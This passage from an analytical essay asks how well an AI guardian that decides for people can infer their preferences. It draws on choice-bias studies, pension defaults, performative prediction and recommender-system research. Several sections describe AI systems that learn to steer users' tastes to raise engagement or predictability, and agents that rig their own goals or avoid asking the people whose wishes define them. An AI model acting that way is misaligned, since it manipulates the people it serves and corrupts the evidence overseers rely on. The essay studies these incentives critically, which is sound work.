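The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what she got and what she expected. The learning rate, a, sets how much she changes her expectation in response. Cockburn and colleagues propose that free choice amplifies the effect of positive errors, which occur when things go better than expected.

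Suppose an option gives one point half the time and nothing otherwise. A learner who adjusts her estimate of its value, V, at the same rate after good and bad surprises will end up around 0.5, which is correct. If she uses a rate of 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, the upward and downward moves balance only when 0.2 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V. Her estimate then settles around 0.67, so she overvalues the option by a third however often she tries it.

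Cockburn and colleagues support their model with behavioural and genetic evidence, and argue that the preference for freely chosen options is a by-product of a mechanism that sharpens learning signals. In 2020 Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues compared free and imposed choices in four experiments. When people chose freely, they gave more weight to outcomes that confirmed their choice than to those that counted against it. When the experimenters told them what to pick, they learned roughly equally from good and bad outcomes. In its account of the study, *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, the École normale supérieure in Paris suggests that people interpret events differently depending on how much control they think they have.

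*My choice, my actions* (2024), an experiment that recorded electrical activity in the brain, starts from evidence that freedom to choose increases the processing of both positive and negative feedback. It attributes this closer monitoring to self-determination rather than to how useful the outcomes are. People who choose for themselves may attend more closely to the outcomes and still interpret them too optimistically.

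This is a problem for anyone who argues that a guardian destroys clean evidence of what people want by taking away their free choices. If Daniel had picked joinery himself, he might like it at thirty partly because he had got into the habit of discounting his bad days there. If the guardian had assigned it to him, he might have judged it more accurately. An observer could learn more about how good a job is for someone like Daniel from people who had no say in taking it than from people who chose it.

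How much this bias matters depends on whether liking a job resembles estimating a payout. In the learning tasks, an option has a true value, so a researcher can say that someone overvalues it. There is no true value against which to check Daniel's liking for joinery. If he remembers his good days better and enjoys the work more as a result, that may just be part of what he now prefers. The bias does show, though, that free choice shapes preferences as well as revealing them. A guardian that compared the lives it assigned with lives people had picked for themselves would be comparing two sets of preferences, each partly shaped by how it came about.

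### Whether tastes change at all

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker denied that tastes change in this way. In their 1977 paper "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", they proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, skill or experience. In their best-known example, someone who listens to a lot of good music comes to spend more time on it, which looks like an acquired taste. Stigler and Becker say that her underlying taste for musical enjoyment is the same as before, but that listening has made her better at getting enjoyment out of an hour of music.

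If they are right, Daniel at nineteen already had all the tastes that matter. A year of joinery would have given him skill and information, and he would have ranked the two jobs differently because he could get more out of joinery. This helps the defender of guardianship in one respect, because the guardian would have a fixed standard for comparing Daniel's life as a nurse with the life he might have had as a joiner.

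It does not remove the guardian's problem, however. Daniel's ranking of actual jobs would still depend on his history, which determines what he is good at enjoying. The guardian would need to predict how much skill he would have built up in a life he never led. Stigler and Becker's view is also very hard to test, since almost any change in taste can be redescribed as a change in some unmeasured skill. The blind-choice result, though a small effect in a small study, is the kind of case that is hardest to explain on their view. Pressing a button gave the participants no new experience of Greece or Thailand and made them no better at enjoying a holiday there, yet their ratings went up.

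Douglas Bernheim and colleagues took almost the opposite view in "A Theory of Chosen Preferences" (2021). In their model, people choose their preferences to some extent, by adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. How readily they do this depends on their "mindset flexibility". A person with an inflexible mindset judges the future by the worldview she has now, while a more flexible person gives weight to the worldview she expects to have by then. Suppose Maria cares little for the countryside but may have to move there. If she is inflexible, she will expect a dull life there. If she is flexible, she may decide to become someone who likes walking, and take into account how much she will then enjoy it.

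In this theory, what people choose is an outlook, and they could go on choosing outlooks under a guardian that made all their practical decisions. Daniel, assigned to nursing, could still decide whether to see it as a vocation or as a way to pay the rent. Guardianship would therefore leave one way of forming preferences intact. But the assignment would also have given him a reason to adopt the outlook that suits nursing, so his contentment would still be weak evidence in its favour. (Whether preferences that people fit to their circumstances should count at all is a separate dispute.)

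### Which preferences depend on choosing

Some preferences hardly depend on choosing. People don't have to make a choice to prefer not burning a hand. Hunger, thirst and tiredness change what people want from hour to hour without any decision. Slower changes can also happen without one. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that older people put more weight on close relationships, and that the economic security people grew up with affects their values for life. A guardian that decided about Maria's pain relief would lose very little of the evidence it needs.

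Many everyday tastes depend on experience, regardless of who arranged it. Psychologists have found in many domains that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. *On the origin of the reward function* describes how classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food, can also give value to something that was neutral. That value then affects later decisions. Tastes in food and music probably form largely in these ways, and children acquire many of them from meals and songs their parents picked. If a guardian served Maria a wide range of dishes, she could develop preferences about them without ever ordering for herself. The guardian would lose more of its knowledge of what she wants if it served only what it already expected her to like, because she would never develop preferences about the rest.

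Making a choice adds to a person's preferences when the options are close and the person has no firm view, as with two holiday destinations or two prints in the middle of a ranking. The experimental evidence is strongest for these choices, and a guardian's mistakes in them would usually do the least harm.

The preferences that depend most on choosing are probably those about how to trade one good thing against another, such as security against interesting work, or a friend's restaurant against a pension. Daniel can learn from experience what a night shift is like, but that does not settle how many night shifts a secure income is worth to him. He may have no answer until he has to give something up. Research on constructed preferences makes this plausible, since people's answers to such questions vary so much with how the questions are asked. But no experiment described here followed people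 through a decision of that size, or compared them with people who had the decision made for them.

Most real decisions mix these kinds of preference. When Daniel looks for a flat, he can rely on his dislike of damp whether or not he has rented before. He might learn to like a noisy street by living on it, even if the guardian had put him there. He may work out how much rent he would pay to live near his friends only when he has two flats to choose between and a day to decide.

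## What a guardian can still infer once it decides

A guardian that books Maria's holidays no longer sees her choose them, but it can still ask her how a trip went and use what it knew about her before it took over. How well it can infer what she wants depends on how fast her tastes change, how informative her answers are, and whether the holidays themselves change what she wants. The small model below illustrates how these factors combine. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates about real people.

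### A preference that drifts

In this example, one number represents how active Maria likes her holidays to be. Positive numbers mean more mountains, and negative numbers mean more time on a beach. Her taste starts at 0 and drifts each year by a random amount that averages zero. The variance of this drift, Q, is 1, so a typical move is about one point.

While Maria books for herself, each choice shows the guardian her taste with some error, because she may be tired that week or have found a cheap flight. We call the variance of that error R and set it at 2. The guardian combines its old estimate with the new choice and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Engineers use the same method, the Kalman filter, to track aircraft by radar.

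Let P be the variance of the guardian's error just after it has seen a choice. Over the following year Maria's taste drifts, and the variance grows to P + Q. The next choice cuts it to

(P + Q) × R / (P + Q + R)

After enough years the growth and the cut cancel out, so this expression equals P. Rearranging gives

P² + QP − QR = 0

With Q = 1 and R = 2, P = 1, so the guardian is typically wrong by about one point. It stays that accurate as long as Maria keeps choosing.

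Suppose the guardian does the booking and only asks her afterwards whether she enjoyed herself. People give vague and polite answers to that question, so set R at 20. The same equation then gives P = 4, a typical error of two points. The evidence is ten times noisier than before, but the typical error has only doubled. Weak evidence that keeps arriving is very useful when tastes change slowly, which is a point in favour of guardianship. If the guardian gets no evidence at all, the variance grows by 1 a year and reaches 11 after ten years, a typical error of 3.3 points.

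### When the holidays change the taste

So far Maria's taste has drifted in the same way whoever did the booking. But people often come to like what they get repeatedly. Suppose that each year her taste also moves 20% of the way towards the holiday she is given:

new taste = old taste + 0.2 × (holiday − old taste) + random drift

The guardian decides that mountains would be good for Maria and gives her a 10 every year. At first she wants 0, so the gap is 10. On average the gap then shrinks by a fifth each year, to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1. After ten years it is 10 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.1. If Maria complains in proportion to the gap, her complaints have nearly stopped by then.

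The guardian booked the same holiday ten times and learned nothing. If it treated complaints as a measure of its own accuracy, it would wrongly conclude that it now understood her. Had it sent her to the beach every year, with a −10, the gap would also have shrunk to 1.1 and she would have complained just as little. Her contentment is therefore weak evidence for the guardian's policy, as Daniel's was after he became a nurse.

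The pull also makes her easier to predict. Each year it shrinks the guardian's error about her taste by a fifth, which multiplies the variance by 0.8², or 0.64, before the drift adds another 1:

new P = 0.64 × P + 1

This settles at 1/0.36, just under 2.8. So if the guardian knows how strong the pull is, its error variance about what Maria now wants stays below 2.8 even if it never observes her again. A guardian that surveyed her every year and left her tastes alone would do worse, with a variance of 4. An auditor who scored both on how well they predicted her current wishes would therefore give the higher score to the guardian that changed her tastes and stopped observing her.

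### What she would have wanted

Maria's counterfactual preference is the taste she would have had if she had kept booking her own holidays. In the model, nothing pulls this taste in any direction as it drifts, so the guardian's uncertainty about it grows by the full 1 a year and reaches 11 after ten years, regardless of what happens to her actual taste.

| Evidence the guardian gets | Do the holidays pull her taste? | Error variance after ten years: present preference | Error variance after ten years: counterfactual preference |
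|---|---|---|---|
| Her free choices | No | 1 | 1 |
| Satisfaction reports | No | about 4 | about 4 |
| None | No | 11 | 11 |
| None | Yes, 20% a year | about 2.8 | 11 |

When the holidays leave her taste alone, the two preferences are the same, and a guardian that loses track of one loses track of the other. Under the pull they come apart. Influence improves the guardian's knowledge of what Maria now wants, while its knowledge of what she would have wanted decays. (Which of the two should count as her interest is a moral question that the arithmetic does not touch.)

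If the same events would have moved Maria's taste with or without the guardian, and the guardian knows the strength of its pull, it might be able to subtract its own influence. One exact measurement of her taste after ten years would cut the variance from 11 to about 3.4. With exact measurements at the takeover and every year afterwards, the guardian could recover the counterfactual preference completely, so the pull alone does not destroy the information.

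Both conditions are demanding. A guardian that ignored the pull would see a taste of about 9 in the tenth year and conclude that Maria had grown to love mountains by herself, when the best estimate of her counterfactual taste is still 0. The subtraction also works only for changes that happen in both lives. If half of each year's drift would have come from what Maria discovered while planning her own trips, that half never happens under the guardian. After ten years, the guardian's estimate would have a variance of 5 that watching her could not remove, and it would have to predict what she would have discovered. This part of the model assumes that people form preferences by choosing. The size of the loss depends on how much of the drift comes from choosing, which nobody has measured.

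### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Machine-learning researchers study a more general version of this problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their main example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Another of their examples is recommendations, which shape people's preferences and so affect what they consume.

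Developers usually respond to such effects by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the new data, but the new model then changes the data again. Eventually, retraining may return the same model, because that model is already the best fit to the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and small changes to the model do not change the data too much. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a very broad class of learning methods also reach a stable state, including any that update as data arrive and whose average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks towards zero. A system can therefore settle into a self-confirming state through ordinary learning, even if nobody designed it to manipulate people.

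One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecaster said 50%, and that the chance of heads rises by one percentage point for every five points the forecast is above 50%. A forecaster who starts with 70% will see heads 74% of the time. She changes her forecast to 74% and sees 74.8%, and after a few more rounds she reaches 75%, where the forecast matches the result. Her forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but it is five points above the 70% the coin would have shown without her influence.

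She could get a lower average squared error by forecasting 83%. Heads would then come up only about 77% of the time, so the forecast would be wrong on average. But it would push the coin further from 50%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of the field, separates learning from steering. A system can predict better because it has learned more about people, or because it has moved them to where they are easier to predict. An accuracy score alone doesn't show which happened.

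In Maria's case the problem is worse, because the guardian's pull on her taste has no limit. If the guardian supplies a 10 for long enough, her taste will average 10, and a guardian retrained on her current taste will book another 10. The same is true of −10 and of every number in between. All these policies are stable and have the same error variance of 2.8, so the guardian can't use predictive accuracy to choose one holiday over another. Real tastes probably resist more. If something in Maria kept drawing her back towards the beach, the guardian's influence would be only partial, like the forecaster's influence on the coin.

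Stability can be a poor guide even to a system's own performance. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is close to the best available under some conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods that look for stable points converge on the model with the highest error. A more sensitive statistical test might not reveal the steering either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning roughly that no efficient test could tell the two apart.

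Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, covers both predictions that fulfil themselves and predictions that become inaccurate through their own effects. Sometimes prevention is the aim, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who predict an illness in order to stop it. Maria's guardian did the same when it kept her savings out of her friend's restaurant, so she never had the chance to regret the investment or be glad of it. The guardian can learn from the restaurant's accounts whether she would have lost money, but not whether she would have minded.

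### Goals that an agent can rig

The forecaster in these examples has only one goal, accuracy. A guardian also acts on what it learns, so some conclusions may benefit it more than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The paper represents a goal as a reward function, a formula that scores every possible course of events.

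In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. Banking is easier to do well at. It brings a reward of 10 if banking is her goal, while medicine brings 1 if medicine is her goal.

If the child already knows that her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor, she can choose her goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, because the agent's own behaviour changes which goal it should expect to end up with. A process is unriggable if the average of all the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the agent does.

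If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process passes this test, because the child has an even chance of each career whomever she asks. But the parents may disagree, so her choice of whom to ask can still determine the answer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent only discovers by asking questions. The child's process has this property if her parents are certain to agree.

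An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent is meant to get a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one for losing instead. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning.

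Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money (for banking) in one square, a stethoscope (for medicine) in another, and one parent to the east and the other to the west. In one version, both parents would have said doctor if asked. The agent learned to avoid them and go straight for the money. As long as it hadn't asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be correct, so it scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct goal. In another version, the mother would have said banker and the father doctor. The agent could already predict the mother's answer, but it walked to her anyway because only hearing the answer would make banking the official goal. The detour lowered its score by 0.4 points whichever career was correct.

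If a guardian took Maria's taste in the tenth year as its goal, the process by which it learned that goal would be riggable. It could expect her taste to be about 9 if it sent her to the mountains and about −9 if it sent her to the beach. If beach holidays were easier to arrange well, it would have a reason to turn her into someone who likes beaches. Like the agent that avoided both parents, it might also have a reason not to ask her what she wanted in the meantime. Researchers study similar incentives in more realistic settings by simulating recommender systems.

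Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to give the agent a counterfactual goal. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time could write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. They show how to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one in this way, and on the grid the converted agents avoided the mistakes that the ordinary agents made.

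The equivalent for Maria would be a guardian that aimed at the taste she would have had without it. Nothing it supplied could change that target, so it would have no reason to distort the evidence by steering her. But it would still lack evidence about that taste, which is the preference for which its error variance climbs to 11. On the grid, the correct goal was whatever the mother would say, and she could always be asked. After ten years of guardianship, the guardian can't ask a Maria who booked her own holidays what she came to like, because no such Maria exists.

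An uninfluenceable learning process also has a drawback for guardians. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The designers of an uninfluenceable process would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking someone. If they got this wrong, Maria could not easily correct the guardian.

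### What staying in a pension plan shows

Pension defaults are a real case of someone else deciding first. In the United States, many employers run 401(k) plans, retirement accounts funded from workers' pay. Some wait for employees to sign up, while others enrol them automatically and let them leave. According to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, about 40% of private-industry workers participate in savings plans that use automatic enrolment, and a 2022 law requires it in most new 401(k) plans.

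In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea compared employees hired before and after a company adopted automatic enrolment in its retirement plan. Participation was much higher among those hired after the change. A substantial fraction of the employees enrolled automatically also kept the employer's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier hires had chosen for themselves. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice.

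An experiment in Afghanistan removed the second explanation. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) describes how 949 employees of the country's largest mobile phone operator were offered savings accounts. An open lottery set each employee's default contribution at either 0% or 5% of salary, so nobody had reason to think that the default reflected expert judgment. To change it, employees only had to tell the human resources department, which they could do by text message. Two months later, those with the 5% default were 40 percentage points more likely to be contributing, about the same effect as a 50% match on their savings. Yet only 6 of 472 employees actively chose to contribute 5%, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%.

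The six active choices suggest that 5% did not suit the hundreds of people who contributed it month after month, though an observer might have inferred that it did because they had an easy way out. Employees who stay at a default accept it, in the sense that they don't object to it. To endorse it, they would have to judge it better than alternatives they know about, and most of them had probably never worked out the alternatives. Text message reminders made no significant difference to how many people switched, but a financial consultation did get people to switch, especially the part that calculated how much they would save at different rates. Many of these employees may have had no preference about their savings rate, even a hidden one, until someone helped them compare the options.

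The default also changed what people later chose. After six months the company stopped adding to employees' savings, and the researchers asked everyone to decide actively whether to continue. 45% said yes, and participation was 25% higher in the group that had started with the 5% default. That group also reported feeling more financially secure, and still had larger balances two years later. Blumenstock and colleagues suggest that these employees may have formed a habit, or learned the costs and benefits of saving through experience. Either way, a guardian that had enrolled everyone and then polled them would have found more support for saving than if it had not enrolled them.

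This looks like the pull in the model, but the lottery gave the researchers a comparison group. Half of the employees had started at 0%, and their later choices show roughly what the others would have done without the default. Random assignment can show this for a group, though not for any particular employee. A guardian could use the same method only if it left some people alone.

Judging whether a default is good for people is harder still, because it depends on why they stay with it. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, consider four possible causes: the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown. They find that the best default and the size of its benefit depend on which of these explanations is right. A worker who finds the paperwork a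 burden and one who keeps putting off changing her rate could make the same contributions.

In the 401(k) data that Goldin and Reck studied, employees who stayed at the default behaved as if opting out would cost them roughly $2,000. They calculated that if more than about 6 to 9% of that apparent cost, or $120 to $180, is a real cost to the employee, the best policy is to set the default that minimizes opt-outs. If less of it is real, the best policy is to push people to choose for themselves. The choices employees make under a default don't show which of these is true, so a guardian could not learn from more data of the same kind whether it should be deciding.

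Defaults do not fully determine what people do. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaller than We Thought?* that many employees opt out when their plan automatically raises their contributions, and that many withdraw their savings when they change jobs. They estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run. This is some reassurance about how strongly such policies shape people, but employers and economists have this evidence only because employees can refuse, withdraw and leave. A guardian that could override Maria's decision to opt out might never see what she would have done with the money.

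## How recommender systems shift the preferences they learn, in models and simulations

Recommender systems choose which songs, films, products or news stories to show people. They have less power than an AI guardian, because people can ignore what they offer, but they can change the preferences they are trying to learn. Suppose a music service offers Maria five songs. She plays two and skips three, and the service updates its model of her and picks the next five. Hearing the songs also slightly changes what she likes. Many recommender systems treat her tastes as fixed. Researchers have built models in which recommendations change tastes, and most of their results come from simulated users.

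### Clicks that reinforce themselves

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a single user whose interest in each item is a number, μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. When the system shows her an item, she clicks on it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

which is 50% when μ is 0 and about 73% when μ is 1. A click raises her interest by a small amount, δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount.

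Suppose δ is 0.01 and Maria's interest in folk music starts at 1. Each time the service offers her a folk song, her interest has a 73% chance of rising by 0.01 and a 27% chance of falling by 0.01, so on average it rises by 0.0046. As her interest rises, she clicks more often, which makes it rise faster. If she had started at −1, the same process would have moved her towards hating folk music.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. The degeneracy is weak if the interests may come back between excursions, and strong if their distance from the start tends to infinity. They prove that interest in an item is strongly degenerate if the system never stops showing the item, each change in interest is bounded, and interest that is already extreme keeps drifting outwards at some minimum rate.

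In their main simulation the system had 100 items and showed five of them at each of 5,000 steps. They averaged 30 runs for each of five recommenders, which drove interests away from their starting point in this order, fastest first:

1. The "optimal oracle" knows δ for every item and shows the five with the highest values.
2. The "oracle" always knows the user's current interests and shows her five favourites.
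3. Thompson sampling learns from clicks and picks items using random draws from its plausible estimates.
4. The upper confidence bound method also learns from clicks, but tries every new item first and favours items it knows little about.
5. The random recommender ignores the user's interests.

The recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user's preferences, called oracles, changed those preferences the most. A recommender that is still learning uses some of its recommendations to find out what the user likes, while an oracle keeps showing what the user already likes, which reinforces it. A guardian that began with excellent knowledge of Maria would reinforce her preferences in the same way.

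The oracle's knowledge only partly caused the shift, since the oracle also used it greedily. A guardian with the same knowledge could deliberately vary what it gave Maria. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle, interests shifted faster, because the noise sometimes brought in items with a higher δ than the current favourites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the shift. A steady supply of new items worked better for the learning recommenders, because no single item came up often enough for interest in it to become extreme. But both oracles kept driving interests towards extremes however fast the supply grew.

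In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest in the item, as when someone tires of a song, and on average interest is pulled back towards indifference. They write that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but their theorem on strong degeneracy does not cover items with a negative δ.

People also lose interest for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, show that random fluctuations in interest don't stop the feedback loop, but occasional resets limit it. Suppose Maria's interest in folk music can rise by at most 0.005 a step on average, and at each step there is a 1% chance that it drops back to its starting level. Its average rise above that level is then at most 0.005 × (1/0.01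 − 1), or about 0.5. A reset might happen because she has had enough of folk music or because something else in her life has taken its place. Such events are probably common because a music service controls so little of her life. If a guardian also chose her city, job and friends, fewer of these events would be outside its control.

### When changing people improves the score

None of Jiang's learning recommenders was trying to change anyone. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when a system would learn to change people because doing so improves its score. If developers score a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by influencing its users as well as by learning about them. They call a change in a system's data caused by its own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". A recommender can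 cause this by driving some users away or by altering the interests of those who stay. A guardian assigned to Maria alone could do it only by altering her interests.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. A system that learns only from the next click has an incentive to make users more predictable, but its training may never lead it to act on that incentive, because the benefit comes later. They tested this with a program that had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step.

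Under ordinary training, programs almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the distorted prediction. The measure of success had not changed, but copies that happened to distort their predictions scored better later and so survived. In a different test, a standard learning method failed in three of five runs without this selection, even though the researchers had set it to value only immediate reward.

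A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news service. Showing a reader a story increased her interest in its topic, and readers who saw stories they liked used the service more. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, but these also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the makeup of the audience faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so weaker systems may not have been able to exploit the incentive.

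Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the environment so that recommendations change readers. Their result is a measure of how much more change a different training method can produce. They also tried moving recommenders between groups of readers, so that no recommender benefited from its own earlier influence. This largely solved the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the news service.

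Testing many versions of a product and keeping the best-scoring one resembles population-based training. If developers selected guardians this way, by how rarely people object, they could unintentionally end up with one that makes people less likely to object. Making the guardian preserve Maria's present preferences would be a poor remedy, because she should be able to change her mind when she hears a good argument. Krueger and colleagues make this point about people in general, and often prefer a system with no incentive to affect preferences either way.

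Evans and Kasirzadeh studied recommenders that plan ahead, and call it "user tampering" when one learns to alter preferences to earn later reward. According to Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), they showed that even a simple system learns to do this if seeing opposing political views makes users more polarised. They took that assumption from a 2018 study of social media by Bail and colleagues, so the simulated users' reaction has some basis in evidence about people. Sparr then trained agents with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, but says his thesis does not prove that such tampering is happening now.

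### Measuring the shift

People's preferences change even without a recommender system, so limiting the system's influence requires a baseline for comparison. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to make this comparison before a system goes into use, and test it on simulated users.

Each user has a hidden preference, which the simulation represents as a direction on a circle. Items are directions too, and the closer an item is to a user's preference, the more she gets out of it. The system sees only what it showed her and what she picked. To work backwards from her picks to her preference, it needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce choices. In this one,

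probability of picking an item ∝ its share of the list × e^(β × its value to her)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With a high β she nearly always picks what she values most, and with a low β her choices are more erratic.

Carroll and colleagues pick some "safe shifts" in preference that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as a warning, rather than trying to define which changes are bad. One safe shift is no change, which means judging the system by the user's initial preferences. Another is her natural preference shift, ideally the way she would change if she could see all the available content and had full control over her own development. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues approximate it with the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random.

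They then take the items she picked under the system being tested and calculate what those items would have been worth to her under each baseline. They do this for systems that maximise immediate engagement and for long-horizon systems, which maximise engagement over time. They also train penalised versions of both, which give equal weight to engagement and to the two baseline measures.

| System | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-recommender preferences | Total |
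|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training raised engagement by nearly a third, from 5.71 to 7.49. But judged by the preferences users had at the start, the value of what they picked fell from 1.99 to slightly below zero, which a company that looked only at engagement would miss. The system that maximised immediate engagement shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far, so a system can shift preferences without planning ahead.

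The penalised long-horizon system scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the system's engagement score of 5.28 is about 30% below the unpenalised long-horizon system's, and a company might not accept that. The penalised system's high total is less surprising, because they trained it to maximise that total.

Those figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences and the rules by which those preferences change, and no real designer has access to either. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model of the users from 7,500 simulated histories of lists and choices, and used it to score the same systems. Its estimated total for the unpenalised long-horizon system was 8.91, when the true total was 6.33. Its estimate of engagement was too low (5.58 instead of 7.49), but its estimates on both baselines were positive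 (1.28 and 2.05) when the true scores were negative.

The error grew when the learned model was also used to train the long-horizon system. The model then estimated the unpenalised version's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36. Judged by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, that version's true value was −1.83, but the model estimated it at 1.48. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one every time, so a designer using it only to choose between the two would have chosen correctly.

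These errors matter for guardians because they concern what people would have wanted without the system. One likely reason for them is that the histories came from recommenders that steered users fairly little, so the model was trained on few people who had been pushed hard. Carroll and colleagues warn that their estimates can become less accurate when a new system takes users far from the training data. A guardian that tried to estimate what Maria would have wanted if it had left her alone could have the same problem. Its estimates would be least reliable where it had intervened most, and it might rate its own record too highly. One simulation can't show that the errors usually favour the system, and the learned model's total was too low for the penalised system trained with access to the true users (14.87 instead of 16.05).

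The simulation also depends on many assumptions about people. Carroll and colleagues adapted their simulated users from Bernheim's theory of chosen preferences, so the users drift towards preferences they expect their feed to satisfy. They also gave the learned model a correct description of how users choose. The model still worked when that description was somewhat wrong, but did worse as the error grew.

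Carroll and colleagues also built the environment to reward the system for influencing users. Users started near 130 degrees on the circle and were most predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, with β much higher at 270. Under random recommendations they tended to drift towards 80, but the long-horizon system drew them to 270, where it could get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real settings may not reward manipulation in this way, and that nobody had yet measured how much of it occurs in practice.

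### What newer models confirm and correct

More recent work supports the idea that a system can learn a preference accurately while changing it. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a common type of recommender that assumes tastes are fixed. In their model, each recommendation pulls the user's taste towards the recommended item, and the pull weakens over time as tastes settle. With one user, the system's estimate and the user's taste end up at the same point, so the final estimate is correct even though the assumption of a fixed taste is wrong.

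Where they end up depends on how strongly the system favours what it thinks she likes. Suppose there are only two holidays, mountains at +1 and a beach at −1, and a number a sets how strongly it favours her apparent preference. If a is 0, it books at random. In Lankireddy and colleagues' equations, Maria's taste can settle only where

taste = tanh(a × taste)

(The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.) If a is 0.5, the only solution is 0, so she ends up indifferent between the two whatever she liked at first. If a is 2, she ends up near +0.96 or −0.96, depending partly on which way she leaned at the start. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues that exploiting what a system knows pushes people towards extremes. (Lankireddy and colleagues claim that every solution is stable, but with a at 2 the solution at 0 is not, because a taste slightly to either side of it moves further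 away.)

In the same model, random recommendations are a flawed baseline because they pull every user towards the average of the catalogue. If nine of every ten holidays on offer are mountain trips, scored at 10, and the tenth is a beach trip at −10, the average is 8. Random booking would eventually make Maria like mountains, even if she began by loving beaches. An auditor who took this as her natural preference shift would see nothing wrong with a guardian that had shifted her preferences the same way. Carroll and colleagues presented the random recommender only as an approximation and combined it with initial preferences, which helps, but neither Maria's initial preferences nor those produced by random booking are the ones she would have formed by booking for herself.

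In other models, people resist influence more. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes Friedkin and Johnsen's well-known model of opinions, in which people remain attached to their initial views while others influence them. The model has considerable empirical support. Suppose that Maria's taste works like this. Each year it is pulled 20% of the way towards a mountain holiday at 10 and, at the same time, 20% of the way back towards her original taste of 0. It settles at 5, where the two pulls balance. A guardian that knew the strength of both pulls could work back from 5 to 0, so steering destroys less of the evidence than in Jiang's model. However, this recovers only her original taste, not one she would have formed by choosing.

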